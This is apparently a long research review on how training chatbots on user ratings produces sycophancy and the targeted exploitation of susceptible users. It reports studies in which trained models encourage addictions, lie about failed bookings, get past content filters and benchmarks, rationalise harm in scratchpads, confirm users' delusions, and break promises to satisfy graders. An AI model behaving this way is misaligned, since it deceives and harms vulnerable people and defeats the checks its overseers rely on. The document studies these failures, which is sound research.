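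Correction earned more on average than agreement on most prompts, but agreement earned more on roughly 30 to 40% of them. That share was similar for three reward models of quite different sizes and slightly higher when the user pushed back by asking "Are you sure?"

The sign of the gap also predicted which way behaviour moved. When the team applied best-of-N selection to a second language model, generating more drafts increased agreement with the user's mistake on prompts with a positive gap and reduced it on prompts with a negative gap. Some match was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the drafts. The more informative finding is that a gap measured on responses written to instructions carried over to answers that a different model gave without such instructions.

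The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the theorem. The instruction to agree may have made the prose more confident or encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to that style. The reward models were small by the standards of the leading companies. Not every prompt contained a real error. One asked the chatbot for its favourite colour and suggested blue.

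Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement to truth. Some raters may favour a supportive answer even when they know the user is wrong, while others may share the user's misconception and reward the answer that matches their own belief. If the second explanation is important, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the person who holds the mistaken belief is then also the judge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings by strangers. They did not test this, but a simple test would be to have both the people who wrote a set of prompts and other people rate the same answers.

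If the conjecture is right, it is a reason against training on users' reactions, since users who press thumbs-up in a live chat are rating answers to their own prompts. The same reasoning applies to weaknesses other than mistaken beliefs, such as cravings. A paid rater who reads a message from someone craving a drug does not share the craving and can see that encouragement is bad advice.

### When honest help closes the gap

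One objection is that exploitation has no special advantage. People like good advice, and a chatbot that can earn a high reward by helping doesn't need to flatter. The prompts on which the truth scored higher support this objection, as does the commercial success of products that are simply useful.

The mathematics partly supports the objection, but equal reward is not enough for it to hold. If endorsement and candour always earn the same reward, training doesn't change their odds, and the chatbot keeps endorsing bad plans 20% of the time. Even that may be optimistic, because *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes simulations in which training can exaggerate whichever of two equally rewarded ways of doing a task the model began with.

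Candid answers also vary in reward. Suppose four in five are curt and earn −0.1, while one in five is tactful and earns 0.4, the same as an endorsement. At a pressure of 5, endorsement rises to 48% instead of 65%, because tactful answers also become more common. With more pressure, endorsement rises further and settles at about 56%, because the curt answers are eliminated and the other two kinds keep the base policy's ratio of 20 endorsements to 16 tactful answers. If tactful answers earn slightly more than endorsements, say 0.5, a pressure of 50 reduces endorsement to below 1%.

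Honest help therefore closes the gap if the model already gives honest answers that the same users like at least as much, and does so often enough for training to reinforce them. That seems achievable for someone with a weak business plan, who may well enjoy a good suggestion more than empty praise. It is harder to imagine for a gambler chasing his losses, who is unlikely to click on any advertisement for debt advice as often as on one for free casino bets. Developers can instead change the reward, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making the model agree more.

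### Whether the model has to aim at reward

The covariance theorem doesn't require a model to know what reward is. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. His example of hacking without seeking is a game-playing program that had no concept of reward but steered a boat in circles, collecting points instead of finishing the race. A chatbot could similarly learn a habit of soothing anxious people because it happened to score well.

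Some models do seem to track reward more directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its capabilities, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The team then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

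The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In coding tests where the grader's preferences conflicted with users', the later versions also tended to side more with the grader.

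These tests used coding and office-style tasks, and none measured whether a chatbot exploits the person it is talking to. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model may rely on simple rules of thumb about what satisfies users, and reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training. The finding also may not generalize to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find it.

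A model can exploit users without seeking reward, but reward-seeking would make exploitation harder to contain. A chatbot that has learned to reassure users will do so mainly in conversations like the ones where it learned to, but one that works out what each user would reward could exploit a weakness that never came up in training. The rarity of that behaviour in the base policy would offer little protection. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model of training, proposes that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, because reasoning about reward works on all of them while each habit works on only a few.

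## Exploiting susceptible users only, or changing toward everyone

In the worked example above, a chatbot that could tell its users apart endorsed more bad plans for susceptible users and fewer for everyone else, while a chatbot that couldn't endorsed them at one rate for all users. Three experiments show which of these happens when researchers train real language models on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom reward answers that are bad for them.

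### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot advised Pedro, began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They trained it in four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft. In the advice setting, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the booking setting, the chatbot used a software tool that always failed, but users couldn't see the failure. In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

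In each round of training, the chatbot talked to a new batch of users played by a second language model, which also rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on these labels, and then began again with the updated model.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Before training, the chatbot behaved well apart from some lapses in the advice setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. A pharmacist addicted to scratch cards told the therapy chatbot that she was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more. It called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. The booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The advice chatbot left out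 the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and more users made that choice. Similar changes appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

### Targeting 2% of users

The team then split the therapy users into susceptible users, who rewarded encouragement of their habit, and others, who rewarded good advice. The chatbot also received notes on each user, like those a product with memory might keep. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful habits in that 2% and behaved properly with everyone else.

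A model can easily infer whom to exploit from a note that a user is gullible, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues in populations where half the users were susceptible. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to exploit the susceptible users faster from these notes than from notes about gullibility. They suspect that the word "gullible" initially makes a safety-trained model more careful.

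In another version, the chatbot had no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so it could tell them apart only by how the conversation continued. After training, it still mostly targeted susceptible users, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with them, but it also did so in 20% of conversations with the others.

### Reasoning that justified the harm

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before it replied. It wrote that it needed to validate Pedro's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and that methamphetamine was the key to his feeling worthy and hopeful. The team then changed his character notes to describe a man open to other ways of managing stress, but kept his message the same. This time, the chatbot discussed the dangers of relapse in its scratchpad, then challenged his belief that he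 needed the drug.

In its scratchpad, the chatbot rarely referred openly to keeping a user hooked. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even in cases the team had written to make this as difficult as possible. The chatbot had not used a scratchpad during training, so training had never directly rewarded these justifications. Williams and colleagues call the result "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do.

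The scratchpads are weak evidence of what the chatbot intended, because the prompt repeatedly instructed it to find the root of its motivation and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. But most of what this chatbot wrote sounded caring, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch exploitation by reading a model's reasoning.

### Safety data, a filter and benchmark scores

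One attempted remedy was to mix in examples from standard safety datasets, in which people had judged which replies were helpful or harmless. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data.

The other remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, filter harmful conversations out of the training data, however highly the user had rated them. The filter often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the team told the filtering model that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding errors was deceptive. The chatbot stopped lying about its bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking, for example by casting doubt on the trip. The filter often missed this subtler tactic.

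In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. It learned from borderline conversations that passed the filter, and its behavior then became more harmful than anything in them.

Williams and colleagues tested their models on two standard benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Scores often didn't change, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training. The test questions contain no notes about a dependent user, so they don't trigger the targeted behaviour. Mixing in safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so a company that relied on these tests could have wrongly concluded that it had fixed the problem.

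### When larger models exploit more

The 2% result came from one model in one setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the therapy, advice and political settings so that half the users in each were susceptible, and trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much more each model encouraged harm, or echoed the user's politics, when the user was susceptible.

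Larger models tended to exploit susceptible users less in the therapy setting but more in the advice setting. The rank correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84 in the therapy setting and +0.81 in the advice setting. A value of −1 would mean that every larger model exploited susceptible users less than every smaller one. The correlation was +0.72 in the political setting, but that figure depends heavily on individual models.

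Both the therapy and advice settings involve a user tempted by something harmful. To find out why the results differed, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to make it more like the therapy one. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the tendency of larger models to exploit more. Adding notes that described the user as vulnerable had a small and unreliable effect. Finally, the team drew both groups' messages from the same pool, so that writing style no longer revealed who was susceptible. The pattern then came close to that of the therapy setting.

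Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, such as being given the role of a therapist, but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle cues. The original advice setting had only a subtle cue, how strongly the message seemed to seek approval. In one of the paper's examples, an aspiring fashion model writes that successful people in the industry smoke to stay thin, and asks whether to start. The chatbot replies, "I think you'd be a fool not to try". But a new parent who asks for healthy ways to manage stress gets sensible suggestions.

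The experiment tested only eleven models, all far smaller than today's leading systems. But it shows that a model can look safe in a conversation labelled as therapy and still exploit someone who brings a similar problem to a general-purpose chatbot.

### How on-policy training gives some protection

Larger chat models were safer in the therapy setting because of their safety training rather than their size. Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two base models with about 7 billion parameters that had no prior chat or safety training. Both exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

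The training method helps explain this protection. The model wrote five replies to each message, and training reinforced those that scored better than the rest. Researchers call this on-policy training because the model learns only from its own current replies. If safety training has made harmful replies very rare, usually none of the five is harmful, so there is no harmful reply to reinforce.

Williams and colleagues also trained on the model's own replies, but they selected from a much larger pool. If one reply in a hundred is harmful and users rate such replies above all others, then one or two of every 160 conversations would be harmful, and these would be among the ten that count as thumbs-ups. Harmful replies would then make up about 16% of the positive examples. With only five replies per message, about 95% of messages would produce no harmful reply. Eshuijs and colleagues think such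 differences may partly explain why earlier work found less protection, though they did not train the same models both ways.

In the therapy setting, a chatbot could also earn more reward by helping honestly and becoming a better conversationalist. Susceptible users gave higher scores to replies that asked them questions and lower scores to replies that refused or were full of warnings. The harmfulness of a reply explained only 5% of the variation in reward, compared with 29% in the advice setting and 65% in the political one. These percentages depend on the replies the models happened to write, so they don't show that the simulated users cared less about encouragement in the therapy setting.

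The protection can also fail without warning. In the therapy setting, a 4-billion-parameter model showed no sign of exploitation for the first half of its training, then became more exploitative than the two smaller models in its family. At the start, it had looked as safe as the larger models that did not become exploitative. Most safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would become exploitative. A sycophancy test predicted it in the advice setting but not in the therapy setting.

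### A lower bar for everyone

In both of these experiments, the chatbot usually had some clue about who was susceptible. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the chatbot has almost no clue. The paper used RLVER, an existing system for training empathetic chatbots, in which a language model plays a user with a personal problem and the user's final emotional state determines the reward. In RLVER's standard set of 500 user profiles, about a quarter of the users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The chatbot doesn't see this goal, and a user's opening message gives little hint of it.

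The team trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct several times, varying the share of these validation-seeking users from none to half. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in half of these posts. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

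Before training, the chatbot endorsed 34% of the posters at fault, and training without validation-seekers left that figure at 34 to 36%. For every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population, endorsement of posters at fault rose by 3 to 4 points, depending on which of two language models judged the replies. The rise was smaller with a third, more lenient judge. The posters were not validation-seekers from the training population, so the chatbot had become more likely to endorse anyone, which is a threshold shift.

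The model might have lost its ability to tell who was at fault, or it might have kept it and endorsed people more readily. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, which distinguishes discrimination from the criterion. In a smoke alarm, discrimination is how well the sensor distinguishes smoke from steam, and the criterion is how strong the signal must be before the alarm sounds. Lowering the criterion makes the alarm sound more often for both fires and showers, although the sensor works as well as before.

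Training lowered the model's threshold for endorsing posters, meaning telling them they had done nothing wrong, but it still distinguished posters at fault from the others as well as before, or slightly better. Before training, it endorsed 34% of posters at fault and 61% of the others. The measured trends imply that these rates rise to about 50% and 79% when half the users seek validation.

Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters. When they asked to be told directly if they were in the wrong, training still raised the model's endorsement of those at fault by 11 points, compared with 13 points without the request. The request had also made little difference to the model's answers before training.

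The effect did not depend on using emotions as the reward. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model that scored the whole conversation but was not given the user's goal or told to reward agreement. Endorsement rose by at least about three-quarters as much as in the original experiment, probably because the conversations included signs of how pleased the user was. A company that replaces thumbs-ups with an apparently neutral score for conversation quality may therefore introduce the same bias.

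The usual benchmarks also missed a change toward everyone, though one would expect it to be easier to notice than targeting. On a standard sycophancy test, the trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original, while endorsement of posters at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. A measure of validation didn't rise at all, because it mostly counts warmth, and a reply can be warm and still tell someone they were wrong. Zhang and colleagues found the shift only because they scored replies to posters at fault separately.

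In tests of chatbots that other developers had trained for empathy and released, five of the six usable ones were more likely than their original models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. In one of them, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because these chatbots differ from their originals in several ways. The effect had been predicted in advance for two of them, but only one clearly showed it.

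Penalizing endorsement in the reward did not reliably solve the problem. The same penalty lowered endorsement in one training run and raised it in another, and Zhang and colleagues don't recommend any of the versions they tried.

### What decides between the two outcomes

When Zhang and colleagues revealed each user's goal to the chatbot during training, the same method taught it to target users who wanted validation. The trained chatbot endorsed at least 96% of the posters who stated that goal, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters who stated other goals less often than the original model did, except for those who asked for honesty, whom it endorsed about 3 percentage points more often.

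Whether a policy exploits only susceptible users or changes toward everyone depends largely on whether it can distinguish susceptible users from the rest, as in the worked example. With partial information, the result falls between the two, as with the therapy users who opened with identical messages.

The cue that marks a user as susceptible may not need to be related to the weakness. In Williams and colleagues' work, a favourite colour was enough. Zhang and colleagues used a meaningless tag in one training run, and the model did not learn to target the tagged users. But the model came to earn its reward differently in that run than in the others, so we can't tell from it whether arbitrary cues work in general.

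Other users' reactions do not always stop a policy from changing toward them too, since even users who would prefer to be challenged can't reward a chatbot for challenging them if it never does. In Zhang and colleagues' training conversations, the chatbot seldom challenged anyone, and its endorsement of users who wanted to reflect on their behaviour rose from 71% to 92%.

### Memory and personal profiles

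A commercial chatbot can get information about a user from the current conversation, stored notes about past ones, or a profile. Several studies have tested how this information affects already-trained models.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models questions from invented users and counted how often each model agreed when it should have corrected or questioned the user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

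The way a product stores memories also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with a memory system than in models that read the earlier conversations directly. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation, possibly because it reduces a long history to a few statements about the user, which are easy for a model to agree with. In *PersistBench* (2026), most models nearly always endorsed the beliefs they had stored about a user, with an average failure rate of 98.6% on financial questions. Switching memory off reduced these failures substantially.

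*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) generally linked memory profiles to more agreement, but found no such increase in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at building profiles.

These studies show that personal information of the kind that products store already changes whom a model agrees with. None of them trained a model on users' reactions, so they don't show that training led a model to exploit anyone. If a company does train such a product on its users' reactions, the model has an incentive to target susceptible users and the information it needs to do so. Removing the memory would take away some of that information, but the experiment with identical opening messages suggests that a chatbot can learn a good deal about a user from a single exchange.

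### The objection that the users were scripted

In all three training experiments, the researchers decided which simulated users would reward a bad answer. In Eshuijs and colleagues' therapy setting, for instance, the rating model could be told that the user wanted to drink and was looking for a justification. One can object that a chatbot trained on such ratings only learns what the researchers wrote into them.

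The objection is correct that the experiments can't support the argument's first premise, that some people reward outputs that harm them, because the experiments assume it. But nobody instructed the chatbot to respond to the reward by treating 2% of users differently, talking people out of booking or ignoring requests for honesty. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is, and they acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic.

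Simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were wordier and more uniformly polite than real people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15.3% of people's. Real feedback is therefore probably messier, and training would need more of it to pick out a small group. But a large company has plenty of feedback, since 2% of 100 million users is 2 million people.

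Simulated users can also understate a chatbot's incentive to agree. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It tended to object to claims it judged incorrect, sometimes including beliefs held by the user it was playing. A chatbot trained on this simulator's objections would have less incentive to avoid disagreement than one trained on real users' objections. Two Claude-based simulators came much closer to real users in this respect, so the bias depends on which model plays the user.

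When Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant on heart reactions from real users, the most visible change in live use was a more positive and bubbly tone. Even the version that gave hearts a low weight received 9.7% more of them. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely react well to being refused. Filtering such cases out of the reward model's training data helped only marginally, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

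Han and colleagues' reward model took up to ten turns of the conversation as input along with each reply, so it could have learned that some kinds of users reward replies that others don't. The overall rate of hearts can't show whether the assistant learned to treat those users differently. If the assistant had begun giving harmful encouragement to 2% of its users, and they had liked that encouragement, the rate would have risen only a little further.

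## The wish to be agreed with: sycophancy and real users' ratings

Researchers scripted the simulated users in those experiments to reward bad answers. Real people enjoy hearing that they are right, and companies collect millions of their ratings. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, even when the agreement harms them, the argument's first premise holds for at least one very common weakness.

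### What raters prefer

The finding that human preference data favour agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The paper examined choices that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had collected by asking people which of two responses was more helpful. It described each pair by 23 features and looked for those that predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that a response would be chosen. People also preferred truthful responses, all else equal.

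In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the question, distinguishing warranted from unwarranted agreement with users' claims. They used a language model to grade how far each response sided with the user in three datasets of human choices between responses. In Anthropic's dataset, people preferred the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a margin of 10.6 percentage points; in the remaining cases, the two responses were equally agreeable. The margin was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put questions to two models and vote for the better answer, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Many of the positive margins came from cases where agreement was warranted, such as when the user made a correct factual claim.

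When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in Anthropic's collection, but lost by 2.3 in Community Alignment. On Chatbot Arena, the overall preference for agreement grew from 7.8 points when the user's claim mattered little to 16.3 when it mattered a lot. In Anthropic's collection, it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9.

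Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so its result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that such ratings favour sycophancy more than strangers' ratings do. But the collections also differ in their questions, in the models that wrote the answers and in what people were asked to judge, so the comparison isn't a clean test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train a model on these choices. Still, a company that collects ratings mainly from personal conversations can't rely on the weak average preference for agreement, because the preference may be much stronger in those conversations.

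### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

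OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it added that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

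Giving users' thumbs ratings more weight in the reward can switch training from favouring candour to favouring flattery. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs data make up a fifth of the total reward, the candid answer still scores 0.14 points higher overall. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer scores 0.02 points higher.

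OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward and got a more sycophantic model, but it did not publish a comparison with a model trained without those ratings, so it is unclear how much of the change they caused. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

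OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Although the automated tests generally looked good, none of those the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in a live test liked it, and OpenAI released it on the strength of their reactions. A sycophantic model will tend to pass a live test of this kind, because the test measures whether people enjoy the conversation while the model is flattering them.

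OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over personality or deception problems, even when live tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either account to stop training on users' ratings.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is further evidence that companies train on such rewards. Han and colleagues found that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was good at recognizing a cheerful tone but seemed poor at telling factual responses from false ones. OpenAI and Meta both gave real users a model trained on user reactions, although OpenAI withdrew its model within days and Meta's results come from a live trial.

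### Risky conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt Claude's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards.

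Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts the rate at about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was more common, at about one conversation in 300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

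The risk also depended heavily on the topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation was risky. This could be because Claude gave worse answers to people in trouble, or because people in trouble ask more dangerous questions, such as whether to cut off a relative. The same language model rated both vulnerability and risk, so it may also have treated distress itself as a sign of danger. The correlation shows where to look for exploitation, but it doesn't establish that any took place.

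### When a chatbot confirms a delusion

Some of the severe cases involved people who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Over dozens of messages, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Some of these users asked whether they were crazy. Other users believed they were prophets or divine beings, and Claude told them this was real. Others brought false medical theories, including the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, and Claude dropped its initial caution when they pushed back.

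When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it most often did so by sycophantically validating something the user already thought. It rarely invented the false belief. Most users sought confirmation and built on it when they got it, and in most of the patterns that Sharma and colleagues identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. This resembles the cycle of anxiety and reassurance that Xu and colleagues describe.

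In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some of these people ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most kept the belief and expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people who are harmed may never return to the chat to mention it.

These descriptions come from summaries that a language model wrote to protect users' privacy, and the team noticed during development that such summaries didn't always match the conversations. The study also doesn't link Claude's replies to any reward. A model could learn to humour people from human writing alone. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models.

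### Thumbs-ups before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation, whether the risk concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

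Approval fell well below average when the transcript showed that the user had already acted against their own values. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition." But approval stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs.

Part of this contrast follows from how the team identified the cases. They often recognized a harmful action by the user's regret, and users who regret something tend to give poor ratings. They recognized an adopted belief partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who say such things tend to give good ratings. The contrast still matters for training, because a thumbs-up given before the message is sent counts towards the reward, and many users who later regret the message will never come back to change their rating.

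The main weakness of this evidence is that it has no counterfactual. The first premise holds only if the same person would rate a harmful reply higher than a helpful one. Sharma and colleagues could compare risky conversations only with other people's conversations, many of which were about something else. They found the same pattern across topics, so the difference isn't just that software users are harder to please. But people who discuss their private lives with Claude may rate it generously whatever it tells them. Users also rated whole conversations rather than single replies, and those who leave ratings are not typical of all users. The data cover only one company's chatbot.

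The team then tested a reward model of the kind companies use in training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used best-of-N selection to see which replies the reward model favoured. Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies.

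This is better than the thumbs-up data alone would suggest, but a neutral reward wouldn't correct a model that already tended to give such replies. The result is also somewhat uncertain, because the model that classified the replies sometimes gave different labels to ones that looked equivalent, which could hide a small effect.

### Experiments with advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. When given Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The 11 included GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, so these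 figures describe an older generation of chatbots.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

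In the third experiment, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship in other ways. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where willingness to repair fell by 21% and 28%. The team also asked participants to write to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsement.

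Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. These ratings are the strongest evidence here for the first premise, because similar people rated different replies to the same kind of problem. A company that trained on any of these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to make amends.

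The design of the experiments limits that conclusion. The team left out neutral replies because participants tended to read them as mild endorsement, so the experiments compared only endorsement with disapproval. A tactful reply that helped someone see the other side might have scored as well as the flattering one. It is also unclear how many participants in the third experiment had been at fault, so for some, reluctance to apologize may have been reasonable. The team measured participants' intentions right after the conversation and did not track what happened to their relationships.

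Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait, such as age or personality, that significantly changed how much people preferred the sycophantic model. If nearly everyone prefers endorsement to criticism, few users' ratings would reward candour, and training would probably lower the chatbot's threshold for agreeing with all users.

### Training for warmth

A company might train a model to have a kinder tone without rewarding agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a model's tone can be changed without changing the content of its answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the meaning. Then they trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses.

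The warmer models made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. When the user also stated a wrong belief, the increase was 11 points. General knowledge and mathematical ability stayed about the same in all but the smallest model, so most of the models had not simply become less capable. Training three of the models on a colder rewrite of the same conversations produced no comparable loss of accuracy.

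The gap in errors between the warm models and the originals was largest when users expressed sadness, widening from 7.4 points to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to yield to sad people as a side effect of learning to sound kind. It doesn't show that models learn to exploit users' sadness for reward, because these models learned by imitation, without a reward. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from.

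Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rewarding appealing values could make a model sycophantic. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write a scoring guide for each. Nobody asked for flattery, but the guide for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained separate copies of a small Llama model on scores from each guide and from a second guide that rewarded the opposite of the value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap grew throughout training and appeared for all 20 values. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, models trained to express the value were more sycophantic than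 their opposites in some cases and less in others, so the problem is how particular guides define kindness, not the practice of rewarding good qualities.

### Whether people knowingly want support

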